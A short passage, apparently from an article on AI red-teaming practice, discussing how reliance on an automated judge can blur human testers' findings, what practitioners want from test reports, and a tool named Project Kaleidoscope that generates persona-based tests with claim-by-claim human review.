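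A developer who received these reports might think that 71 people had independently judged the chatbot's replies, when many had mostly accepted a program's verdict. The four industry practitioners whom Park and colleagues interviewed wanted to know what the tests had covered and whether they could repeat a successful attack after a fix. They also wanted evidence that the programs helping the testers were reliable. *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026), a separate tool despite its name, addresses part of this problem by generating tests from the viewpoint of invented users, then having people review the answers claim by claim and check the automated judge's scores.
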